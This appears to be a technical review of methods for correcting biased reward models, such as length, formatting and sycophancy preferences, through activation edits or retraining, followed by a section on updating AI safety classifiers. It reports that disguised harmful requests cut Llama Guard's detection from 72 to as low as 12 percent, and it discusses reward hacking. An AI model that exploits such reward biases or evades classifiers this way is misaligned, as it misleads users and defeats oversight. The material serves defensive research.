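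SteerRM edits only layers 0 to 9 of the 32 in a Llama-based reward model. To delete features, it replaces the whole hidden state with an autoencoder's reconstruction, so any reconstruction error affects the score. The published autoencoders were trained on the original Llama model, before reward training. Sun and colleagues found that they still reconstructed the reward model's hidden states well up to layer 9. In later layers the errors grew by orders of magnitude and the scores changed unpredictably, probably because reward training had altered those layers the most. The restriction matters little for Markdown, since most of the features that respond to formatting are in layers 1 to 3. Correcting a bias that arises in the later layers would require an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself.

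The main test was RM-Bench, where style favors the right answer on Easy and the wrong one on Hard. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method on the same pairs. It subtracts the average difference between the Markdown and plain hidden states from the hidden state of every response. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over six reward models.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
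| No edit | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points overall, and by between 3.4 and 10.3 points for individual models. Accuracy on Normal, where style plays no part, fell by about a point, so the edit did little harm to the models' judgment of content. None of the models overcorrected. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 30, but most of the effect of style remained, partly because style in RM-Bench includes the amount of detail as well as Markdown. Sun and colleagues tried switching off more features in one model, which narrowed the gap further, but the model's overall score peaked at 30 features.

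The method also needs a few hundred pairs rather than a few dozen. With 50 pairs, only three of the ten features matched those found with 500, and the same model's overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points. With 100 pairs, the model gained only 1.4 points on Hard, compared with 9.2 points with 500.

Subtracting the average difference failed badly. One model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 20.8 percent on Easy and rose to 81.5 percent on Hard, so it strongly preferred plain answers. Most of the others scored close to chance on every split. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is essential, because the average difference mixes formatting with signals about quality. But their experiment doesn't show that a projection would fail in the same way. A projection removes only the part of each hidden state that lies along the direction, so a response with little formatting loses little.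 Their method subtracts the same vector from plain and formatted responses at every layer it edits. Part of the damage may come from pushing the hidden states of plain responses into a region that the later layers never encountered in training.

### Fixing neurons at their median

Shinoda and colleagues edit single neurons, which requires neither a direction nor an autoencoder. They chose five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of 500 RewardBench examples and measured its correlation with each feature. For each feature, they picked the k neurons with the strongest positive correlation and the k with the strongest negative one. An automatic search over 100 settings chose a separate k for each feature.

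When the edited model scores a response, each chosen neuron is fixed at its median value from those 500 examples. This is meant to estimate what the scores would be if both responses had the same length, the same number of exclamation marks and so on. Setting the neurons to zero would also remove the differences between responses, but the median worked better in tests, perhaps because a neuron's usual value disturbs the later layers less than zero does.

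The edits changed only 1.7 percent of neurons in GRM and less than 0.1 percent in FsfairX, and they had little effect on the results. On RM-Bench, GRM gained 1.9 points on Hard and lost 0.5 on Easy, while FsfairX lost 0.8 on Hard. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both models. As Shinoda and colleagues stress, their method avoids the length regression's trade-off between Hard and Easy, but a method that hardly changes the rankings will avoid most trade-offs.

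The way Shinoda and colleagues choose neurons may also limit their method. A neuron that tracks length may be responding to thoroughness, since long answers tend to be more thorough. A neuron can also track length closely without having much influence on the score. SteerRM rules out the first problem by using pairs that differ only in formatting. Shinoda and colleagues found most of their bias-linked neurons in the early layers, where SteerRM also found its formatting features.

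### Editing the reward head

Changing the reward head is more convenient than editing the hidden state that enters it, because the developer replaces one vector and the reward model then runs with no extra computation. Two methods take this approach, and they differ mainly in how they find the directions to remove.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) derives its directions from the reward model's mistakes. It introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length almost the same. For each of eight reward models, *HARVE* targets the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst.

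For each of those kinds they kept only the training pairs that fooled the reward model, meaning those in which the flawed answer got the higher score. They averaged the hidden state of the flawed answer minus that of the sound one, and scaled the result to length one. Since the resulting directions can overlap, they calculated a set of perpendicular vectors that covers the same space. If U is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then P = UUᵀ is the projection onto that space, and the new head is

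w_new = w − αPw.

With a single direction p, Pw is just (w·p)p, which makes this the same formula as before.

Averaging only over fooled pairs, those in which the flawed answer scored higher than the sound one, guarantees that the head rewards the resulting direction. In each such pair, w·(h_flawed − h_sound) is positive, so the average is positive too. An average over all pairs has no such guarantee. For the largest model in the study, the direction estimated from all pairs had a cosine of −0.28 with w, which means that the head already penalized those flaws on average. Removing that direction would have removed the penalty. The drawback of using only fooled pairs is that few examples remain, since there were only about 20 training pairs for each kind of flaw to begin with.

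On the targeted pairs, HARVE raised the sound answer's win rate by an average of 21.1 points. On the kinds of flaw it didn't target, five models improved by up to 4.4 points and three got worse by up to 1.9. The best edit strength, α, ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. Any strength above 1 makes the edited head penalize what it used to reward, and at 2.50 the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. A penalty makes sense for an invented legal authority, which is always a fault, but is harder to justify for a missing caveat, because some answers don't need one. Liu, Bo and colleagues found that raising α eventually lowered accuracy on their own benchmark or on RM-Bench. They balanced the two when they chose each strength, so their RM-Bench results aren't a fully independent check.

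*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method with the same first author, chooses its edits to suit each dataset. It starts with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The researchers trained an encoder, much like a sparse autoencoder, on about 54,000 preference pairs, with one output for each attribute. They matched each output to its attribute using simple measurements, such as word counts, and rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute. The reward model gets no gradient training, so BiasReducer still counts as a patch, but it needs far more data than the few hundred pairs the other methods use.

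The direction for an attribute is the covariance C = Cov(h, z), a vector that records how each entry of the hidden state varies with the attribute. If z could take only two values, for present and absent, C would point the same way as the difference of means. The edit is

w_new = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C,

where λ plays the part of α. The covariance between the edited score and the attribute is w_new·C, and at λ = 1 this is zero. On the data used to estimate C, the score then no longer rises or falls with the attribute. The encoder also provides a more obvious direction, the vector it uses to rebuild the hidden state from z, but removing that vector doesn't have this effect. In tests on three benchmarks, it gained only about half a point on each, whereas the covariance direction gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0.

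The guarantee covers only the average over a pool of responses to different prompts, a weakness it shares with the length regression. Because the responses are natural, the longer ones may also be better, as in the toy example with the direction (0.6, 0.8). BiasReducer limits the damage by measuring accuracy on 13,172 further pairs and choosing, for each attribute, the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. It decides which edits a new dataset needs based on how strongly the scores there vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change those scores, without using human preferences.

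However, the three benchmarks would not reveal overcorrection. The largest gain came on a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent on it. RM-Bench Hard, another of the three, also consists entirely of pairs in which the plainer answer is right. Both teams report larger gains than they got from fine-tuning the same reward models, but those comparisons would not reveal overcorrection either.

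### Why last-layer edits can do too little or too much

People who edit language models have found that the same projection procedure hardly affects one model and ruins the output of another. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, traced both failures to a single cause. They worked out exactly what a projection does at the last layer, where the hidden state directly determines the next token. The edit subtracts a fixed list of adjustments, one for each token in the vocabulary, from the model's token scores. The size of the adjustments is proportional to α and to the cosine of the angle between h and the direction p.

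A cosine measures angles from the origin, but hidden states at the last layer cluster away from it, around a shared direction, m, that has little to do with the content of any particular text. If p overlaps with m, the cosine is substantial for every text, and the edit changes ordinary text that it should leave alone. The edit may also be too weak on the target texts, because p has a length of one and any part of it that points along m reduces the part that distinguishes those texts from others. Raising α doesn't help, because it enlarges the unwanted changes at the same rate. Once the adjustments outweigh the differences between the model's own token scores, the model selects the same few tokens at every step and the output collapses into repetition. This happened to half of the outputs in one model, Gemma-2-9B.

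The remedy is to remove the overlap from the direction before using it:

p_centered = (p − (p·m)m) / ‖p − (p·m)m‖.

Centering the direction requires only an average over ordinary texts and one subtraction. After centering, the share of collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B fell from 50 to 1 percent.

Dang and Ngo studied language models, whose generated text can collapse. Reward models generate no text, but the overlap can still distort their scores. The toy model shows this if its first number stands for the shared component instead of quality. Suppose this component is the same in all the responses being compared, but the examples used to estimate p happened to differ in it, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). Two reward models with w = (1, 0.8) and w = (−1, 0.8) rank all responses identically, because the shared component cancels out, and both have a length bias of 0.8. Yet removing p changes the weight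 on length to −0.192 in the first model, an overcorrection, and only to 0.768 in the second. Centering turns p into (0, 1), and removing this centered p eliminates the bias exactly in both. This kind of overlap could be one reason why the best edit strength differs so much between reward models. Estimating p from pairs that differ only in the attribute should reduce the overlap.

Safety classifiers are more exposed than reward models. The shared component makes the edit add a similar amount to every logit, so a classifier with a fixed threshold blocks a different set of texts after the edit.

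### Biases that a linear edit can't isolate

Fein and colleagues report that sycophancy is hard to remove by editing a reward model's internal representations. They added a suggestion to each question, in the form "I think the answer is X", and compared responses that agreed with responses that didn't. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favored agreement in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though they could identify the right answer when the user offered no opinion. But agreeing with the user was useful when the suggestion was right and the reward model would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

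Removing the direction for agreement reduced both agreement with wrong suggestions and useful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but its useful agreement also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On the maths questions, however, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted more wrong suggestions after the edit, and its useful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent. Useful agreement fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

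A second experiment by Fein and colleagues helps explain this. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of responses by their hidden states, removed the direction it had used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. They scored each classifier on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For long and short answers in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the first classifier scored 0.996 and the second 0.509, so a single direction held almost all the information a linear method could use. Results for hedging were similar. For harmful and useful agreement, the first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77, depending on the model. The two kinds of agreement share a direction, and the hidden state contains little else that a linear method could use to tell them apart.

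On this basis, Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and position bias (a preference for answers at a certain place in a list) as biases that a linear edit can handle. They class sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models as biases that it can't. The evidence is weaker for style than for sycophancy, because in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the classifiers' success at detecting style fell from 0.850 to 0.534 after the removal of one direction, much as it did for position. Whether a linear edit can fix a bias also depends on the reward model. In the same small model, success at detecting length fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that several directions encode it. The position edit cut the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on the maths questions, but left that of Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged at about 7.6.

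Dang and Ngo's analysis leads to a similar limit for language models. An edit along one direction affects a text in proportion to the component of the text's hidden state along that direction. If the target texts have only a small component along every direction that spares ordinary text, no edit strength will remove the behavior without side effects. To avoid rewarding sycophancy, a reward model would have to score agreement differently depending on whether the user is right. Changing the head can do this only if the hidden state already encodes the difference in a form that a linear head can use.

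## The case for retraining the reward model

Advocates of retraining argue that a biased score is only a symptom, and that the cause lies in the preference data and the training objective. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 65 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score difference reproduces that rate, so a perfectly trained reward model gives the longer answer a lead of

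ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62 points.

The training worked as designed. A developer can subtract the 0.62 points afterwards, or remove the direction that carries them, but the next reward model trained on the same comparisons will have the same bias. Correcting the comparisons helps every later model trained on them.

Retraining can also, in principle, fix faults that no edit to the last layer can. Sycophancy is an example. Let a be 1 if a response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and let c be 1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. A good score would rise with the product a·c. If the hidden state holds only a and c, the reward head can compute only

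r = w₁a + w₂c.

Two responses to the same prompt share the same c, so the agreeing one scores 2w₁ higher whether the user is right or wrong. The head therefore has to favor agreement on every prompt or on none. Further training can change the earlier layers so that they compute a·c and add it to the hidden state. The head can then give a·c a separate weight.

It is less clear whether ordinary training does this. Among the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, three from Skywork share a training pipeline but have different base models. They favored agreement with wrong suggestions in 24, 31 and 43 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for the older DeBERTa model. Better training may have helped, but the three models were still substantially sycophantic, and the differences among them suggest that the base model matters as well as the data.

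### Training on counterfactual pairs

The most direct method is to add training pairs so that an attribute such as length no longer predicts the label. A language model rewrites an answer to make it longer, more flattering or more confident without changing its substance, and the reward model trains on the original and the rewrite together. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly reward models favored each of several known biases, including length, sycophancy and vagueness, then fine-tuned on pairs built to counter them.

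The label on such a pair matters a great deal. If the two versions are equally good, the natural label is a tie. Writing Δ for the plain version's lead in score, the loss is then

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ).

Suppose Δ is the plain version's score minus the other version's. If the developer marks the two versions as equally good, the loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 when either version leads by a point. Training therefore stops changing the scores once they are equal. If the developer marks the plain version as better, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls from 0.69 at Δ = 0 to 0.31 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 3. This loss has no minimum, so training keeps widening the plain version's lead, and only the other data or stopping early keeps the model from developing the opposite bias.

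RRM, a method from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), adds training pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other comes from a different prompt, and marks the first as better. It requires no rewrites or list of biases. The response from the other prompt loses regardless of its length or formatting. Suppose the longer response wins 70 percent of the original comparisons. If the developer pairs every chosen and every rejected response with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset, the longer response wins about half of the new pairs, lowering the rate for the whole dataset to 57 percent. However, a reward model can get all the new pairs right by checking the topic, and this teaches it nothing about length when both responses are on topic.

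CROME, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), addresses this by adding two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, a language model has made an answer better or worse in one quality that should matter, such as accuracy. In the second kind, the answers differ mainly in features that should not matter, and the pair is labeled a tie.

### Separating the bias during training

An earlier method, ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), changes the architecture instead of the data. It puts two reward heads on the same hidden state and trains their sum to fit the human preferences. Extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. After training, the developer discards the length head. This resembles removing a length direction from a finished head, except that the layers below train at the same time and can rearrange what they encode. Like Huang and colleagues'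 length regression, ODIN loses useful signal if longer answers in the data really are better.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid naming the bias at all. It passes the text X through a compressed representation Z and trains the model to maximize

I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z),

where Y is the preference label and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term preserves whatever helps predict the label, and the second discards the rest. This should remove features that are irrelevant to the labels. But if annotators favored long answers, length does help predict the labels, and the objective gives no reason to discard it. Someone still has to notice the bias and say that it is one.

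### Finding the biases first

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step by training a language model, the explainer, to read two responses to a prompt and explain in plain words why a particular reward model scored one higher. One explanation might be that the higher-scoring response works through the solution step by step.

Each explanation can be tested by having another language model add the behavior to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. He and colleagues ran these tests on candidate explanations for 4,000 response pairs, then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't. For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of the smallest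 explainer's explanations that passed both tests from 32 to 48 percent. GPT-4o's share was 36 percent. More than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed at least one test, so the tests remain necessary after training.

To find biases, they sampled 50 pairs for each reward model and kept the explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the model disagreed with the human annotator. For RM-Mistral, a language model condensed these into six biases:

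- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning loosely related applications
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

For each bias, He and colleagues drew 500 ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. A second GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one showed the bias. For RM-Mistral, 775 of the 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model with LoRA.

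They also trained a control on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives percent accuracy on three benchmarks. RewardHackBench is the set of sound and flawed answers that HARVE's developers built, JudgeBiasBench contains responses rewritten to be superficially appealing, and JudgeBench tests general judgment.

| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
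|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted mix | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted mix | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
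| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | Targeted mix | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

In the control, ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the gain on RewardHackBench, so that share of the improvement did not depend on the discovered biases. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, the strongest of the three at the start, barely changed.

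Results on RewardHackBench support the claim that biases come from preference data. Its category for sycophantic flaws covers reasoning skewed to suit the user, disclaimers in place of an answer, and missing caveats. Training on ordinary pairs lowered all three models' scores in this category by 2.4 to 5.2 points, although it raised their overall scores. With the targeted mix, FsfairX and RM-Mistral ended above their original level, and Skywork-Qwen-1.7B stayed 2.4 points below it.

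The design also risks overcorrection. In every targeted pair, only the rejected response shows the bias, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the behavior wherever it occurs. But precise statements of uncertainty, one of the six behaviors, are often what a good answer needs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench wouldn't reveal this problem, because in both benchmarks the superficially appealing response is the one that should lose.

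### When retraining overcorrects

The maths test by Fein and colleagues shows such overcorrection. AllenAI-Llama-8B was 25 points less accurate when the correct answer was long. The three Skywork models, whose developers had also curated the training data to discourage a preference for long answers, lost 14, 12 and 7.5 points. The wrong answers averaged only 184 words, so the models were often choosing a short wrong answer over a long right one.

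The same four models still gave longer responses higher scores on the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between score and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers to open questions can be better. A developer who looked only at these correlations might conclude that too much length bias remained and train harder against it, which could make the maths failures worse.

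The evidence that curation caused the penalty is indirect, because Fein and colleagues compared finished models and didn't retrain one with and without the curated data. The explanation is still plausible, since removing pairs in which a long answer won, or adding pairs in which one lost, can teach the model to penalize length itself.

### HARVE against fine-tuning

Two studies compare editing and further training directly. Both favor editing, and both come from researchers who had developed the edit.

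Liu and colleagues compared HARVE, which removes directions associated with particular flaws from the reward head, with fine-tuning on the RewardHackBench training pairs. For fine-tuning, they mixed each of those pairs with either three or five ordinary preference pairs. The table shows how often eight reward models preferred the sound answer, in percent. The fine-tuning results are from the five-to-one mix because it did at least as well as the three-to-one mix on the targeted flaws in every model.

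| Reward model | Targeted: original | Targeted: fine-tuned | Targeted: HARVE | Untargeted: original | Untargeted: fine-tuned | Untargeted: HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
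| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX-8B | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 80.9 |

HARVE did best on the targeted flaws for every model. The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than the better fine-tuning mix. The results in its table average to a gain of 24.0 points, 16.6 more than that mix, so the exact figures are uncertain, but HARVE clearly did better.

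On the untargeted flaws, three of the eight models got slightly worse with HARVE, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all eight. Fine-tuning improved all eight and beat HARVE on five. The targeted flaws make up only 21 to 29 percent of the test pairs, depending on the model. Over the whole test set, HARVE leads fine-tuning by about 3.7 points on average, but by about half a point or less for FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

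HARVE also made some results worse outside RewardHackBench. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, it lowered GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on maths from 36.2 to 28.9 percent, though it doubled accuracy on chat from 31.8 to 64.3 percent. Fine-tuning left both scores almost unchanged.

That last result also suggests that the fine-tuning was light. It used 157 pairs from RewardHackBench and 471 or 785 ordinary ones, for three passes at a low learning rate, or fewer than 180 updates. Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and froze the reward head, so the fine-tuning couldn't change the one vector that HARVE edits. The larger mix did better with the same 157 benchmark pairs, which suggests that more data or longer training would have helped further.

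HARVE needed even less data, estimating its directions from only about 35 fooled pairs per model. The fine-tuning data covered all the legal and professional flaws, including the untargeted ones, which may partly explain fine-tuning's better results there.

A study by He and colleagues provides a useful cross-check because they tested two of the same models on the same test set. Their fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high and roughly 1,600 pairs, none of them from RewardHackBench. FsfairX reached 77.8 percent overall and RM-Mistral 78.7 percent. HARVE's results for the whole test set work out to 78.8 and 80.5 percent, but its starting scores were about a point higher. Heavier fine-tuning on other data therefore came close to matching an edit that used the benchmark's own training pairs.

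### BiasReducer against RRM

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two fine-tuning methods on five reward models. One method adapts RRM, and the other trains on counterfactual pairs for the attributes that BiasReducer edits. The table gives the average gain in points over the unmodified models. In a further experiment, shown in the third row, they chose one edit for each reward model on separate validation data and used it for all three benchmarks.

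| Correction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| One fixed edit | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits chosen per dataset | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

BiasReducer's full version beat RRM by 4.1 and 13.2 points on the two benchmarks that reward overcorrection, because their right answer is always the plainer or shorter one. Its lead was only 2.3 points on JudgeBiasBench, which covers a wider range of faults, including appeals to authority, assertiveness, sentiment and sycophancy. RRM scored higher there for two of the five models, by 77.3 to 75.6 percent on Skywork-Qwen-1.7B and by 78.4 to 74.7 on GRM-8B. BiasReducer's average lead on JudgeBiasBench depends on RM-Mistral, which gained 13.4 points from the edits and only 0.3 from RRM. Without that model,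 RRM's average gain would be slightly larger, at 5.6 points against 5.3.

BiasReducer also had an advantage because its edits were chosen separately for each dataset, and for each of the seven parts of JudgeBiasBench, while the fine-tuned models used one set of weights for everything. The fixed edit is a fairer comparison. It still beat RRM on the two benchmarks that favor plain answers, but gained only 1.0 point on JudgeBiasBench, compared with RRM's 4.6. A developer who can't adjust the reward model for every new batch of data might therefore do better with RRM if the faults are varied.

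Fine-tuning also failed in some cases. On Arena-StyleConflict, fine-tuning InternLM2-7B with RRM lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, and fine-tuning it with counterfactual pairs lowered it by 2.5, while the full version of BiasReducer raised it by 18.9.

Neither study trained a reward model from scratch. RRM was designed for training a reward model from a base language model, but Liu and colleagues applied it to released models that had already learned their biases. Both comparisons are good evidence about quickly correcting a finished model, but they provide little evidence about what the original training could have achieved with better data.

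### What retraining costs

Light fine-tuning needs little computing power. He and colleagues ran each experiment on a single 40-gigabyte graphics card, and training each of the two smaller explainers took about three and a half hours. Preparing the data took more work. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for 4,825 starting examples, another model rewrote responses for the 4,000 pairs used in DPO, and most of the targeted pairs for RM-Mistral failed the final check. Training from scratch means going through the whole preference dataset again. The public Skywork collection that BiasReducer's developers used has about 77,000 usable pairs, about fifty times as many as He and colleagues used to fine-tune RM-Mistral.

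Patching can also damage judgments that were right before. In Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning of RM-Mistral, this depended on the mix of data. With three ordinary pairs for each benchmark pair, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 64.8 percent on polished but flawed answers and from 47.4 to 45.1 percent on off-topic answers. With five, both accuracies rose above their original levels, to 76.2 and 57.5 percent. The benchmark pairs were identical in both runs, so the additional ordinary data seems to have prevented the loss. Ordinary data doesn't always prevent losses, however. In He and colleagues' experiment, RM-Mistral lost 1.9 points on JudgeBench after training on ordinary pairs alone and 1.3 after training on the targeted mix.

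All of these are net changes, which understate how many judgments became wrong. A fine-tuned model that corrects 5 percent of comparisons and makes new errors on another 3 percent shows a gain of two points. Editing can hide losses in the same way. To see both effects, a developer has to score the same pairs with the old and new models and count the corrections and the new errors separately.

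## Safety classifiers: small updates or full retraining

A safety classifier can become less effective after deployment because some users look for ways around it and new kinds of harmful content appear. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it caught 72 percent. When they disguised the same requests in three ways, it caught 50, 20 and 12 percent.

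A classifier can also err in two ways, by missing harmful conversations or by blocking harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.38 percent of the rest stops 95 harmful conversations and about 3,800 harmless ones. An update that catches two more harmful conversations but raises the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent would block another 1,200 harmless ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so a new threat usually requires a classifier that can recognize it.

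Speed matters too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail, updating it by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. Staff could handle only three or four new threats a month.

### Changing the text that a classifier reads

The smallest update changes the classifier's instructions but not its weights. Most classifiers learn a content policy from thousands of texts that people have labelled according to it, so changing the policy means labelling new texts and retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, released with OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), instead take the policy as input alongside each text and reason about how it applies. The moderators of a video game forum could add a rule against posts about cheating, and the model would apply it to the next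 post.

OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, and can change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new products with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. The same approach lets outsiders share policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies for teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

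OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. Reasoning about every text is also slow, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computing power. To save time, the company runs small trained classifiers first and sends only texts on relevant subjects to the reasoning model. A new policy therefore can't help with threats that the small classifiers don't flag.

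In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) automate writing the rules. Their system starts with 100 labelled conversations and has GPT-4o-mini write short rules for detecting each kind of harm. The system broadens a rule that misses a harmful conversation, narrows one that flags a harmless conversation, and merges rules that overlap. If the new set scores worse than the best set so far, the system returns to that best set.

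The score is F1, a common measure for classifiers:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful texts caught, FP the number of harmless texts flagged, and FN the number of harmful texts missed. Harmless texts that the classifier correctly allows don't enter the formula. As a result, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.80 if two thirds of the test texts are harmful.

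Building the rules took 46 minutes and cost about $20. On 652 new conversations, they reached an F1 of 91 percent, compared with 66 percent for Llama Guard and 87 percent for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that also used GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini therefore probably accounts for much of the lead over Llama Guard. The learned rules wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless test conversations.

The evidence that Lattice can keep improving after release is weaker. On 100 conversations about ethics, it compared its rules with a general safety check and found eight conversations that only the general check had flagged. It generated 24 harder variants of them and made five updates, which raised F1 from 86 to 93 percent. But Broadhurst and colleagues measured this gain on the same 100 conversations that prompted the updates. If half of them were harmful, the gain is about seven fewer errors. The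 method also can't detect a threat that the general check misses.

Reverting an update that lowers the score is a sensible safeguard, but it needs labelled conversations, which a developer may not have for new traffic. Comparing only total scores can also hide new errors.

### Editing a classifier's activations

Researchers have published little on correcting a safety classifier by editing its activations, although the arithmetic would be the same as for a reward head. Such an edit might reduce over-blocking, for example by removing a direction that tracks a dialect or a harmless use of "kill". New threats are harder to address this way, because removing a direction can't add a distinction the classifier never learned.

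The closest evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether editing the model's internal activations could help it detect hazards. Before the edits, the model detected 65 hazards and missed 79. Amplifying sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards corrected none of the misses, and amplifying random features also corrected none. Activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state during a run, corrected six misses but made the model miss six hazards it had previously detected. These results come from one model that was not trained as a guardrail, so a purpose-built classifier might respond differently.

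### Adding an expert and freezing the others

Training a classifier on a new threat can cause catastrophic forgetting, because it changes weights the classifier relied on to recognize old threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called RouteGuard to avoid this. It has five small classifiers, or experts, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Another language model, the router, reads each conversation and selects which experts, if any, should check it. The system flags the conversation if any chosen expert finds a violation.

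A developer covers a new kind of threat by training a new expert and updating the router. The old experts stay frozen, which preserves both their correct classifications and their mistakes. The system can still get worse at catching old threats if the updated router sends fewer of them to the right expert. Suppose the router sends 95 percent of cyberattack requests to the cybersecurity expert, which catches 90 percent of those it receives. The system then catches 85.5 percent of cyberattack requests. If a router update lowers the share sent to that expert to 80 percent, the system catches only 72 percent.

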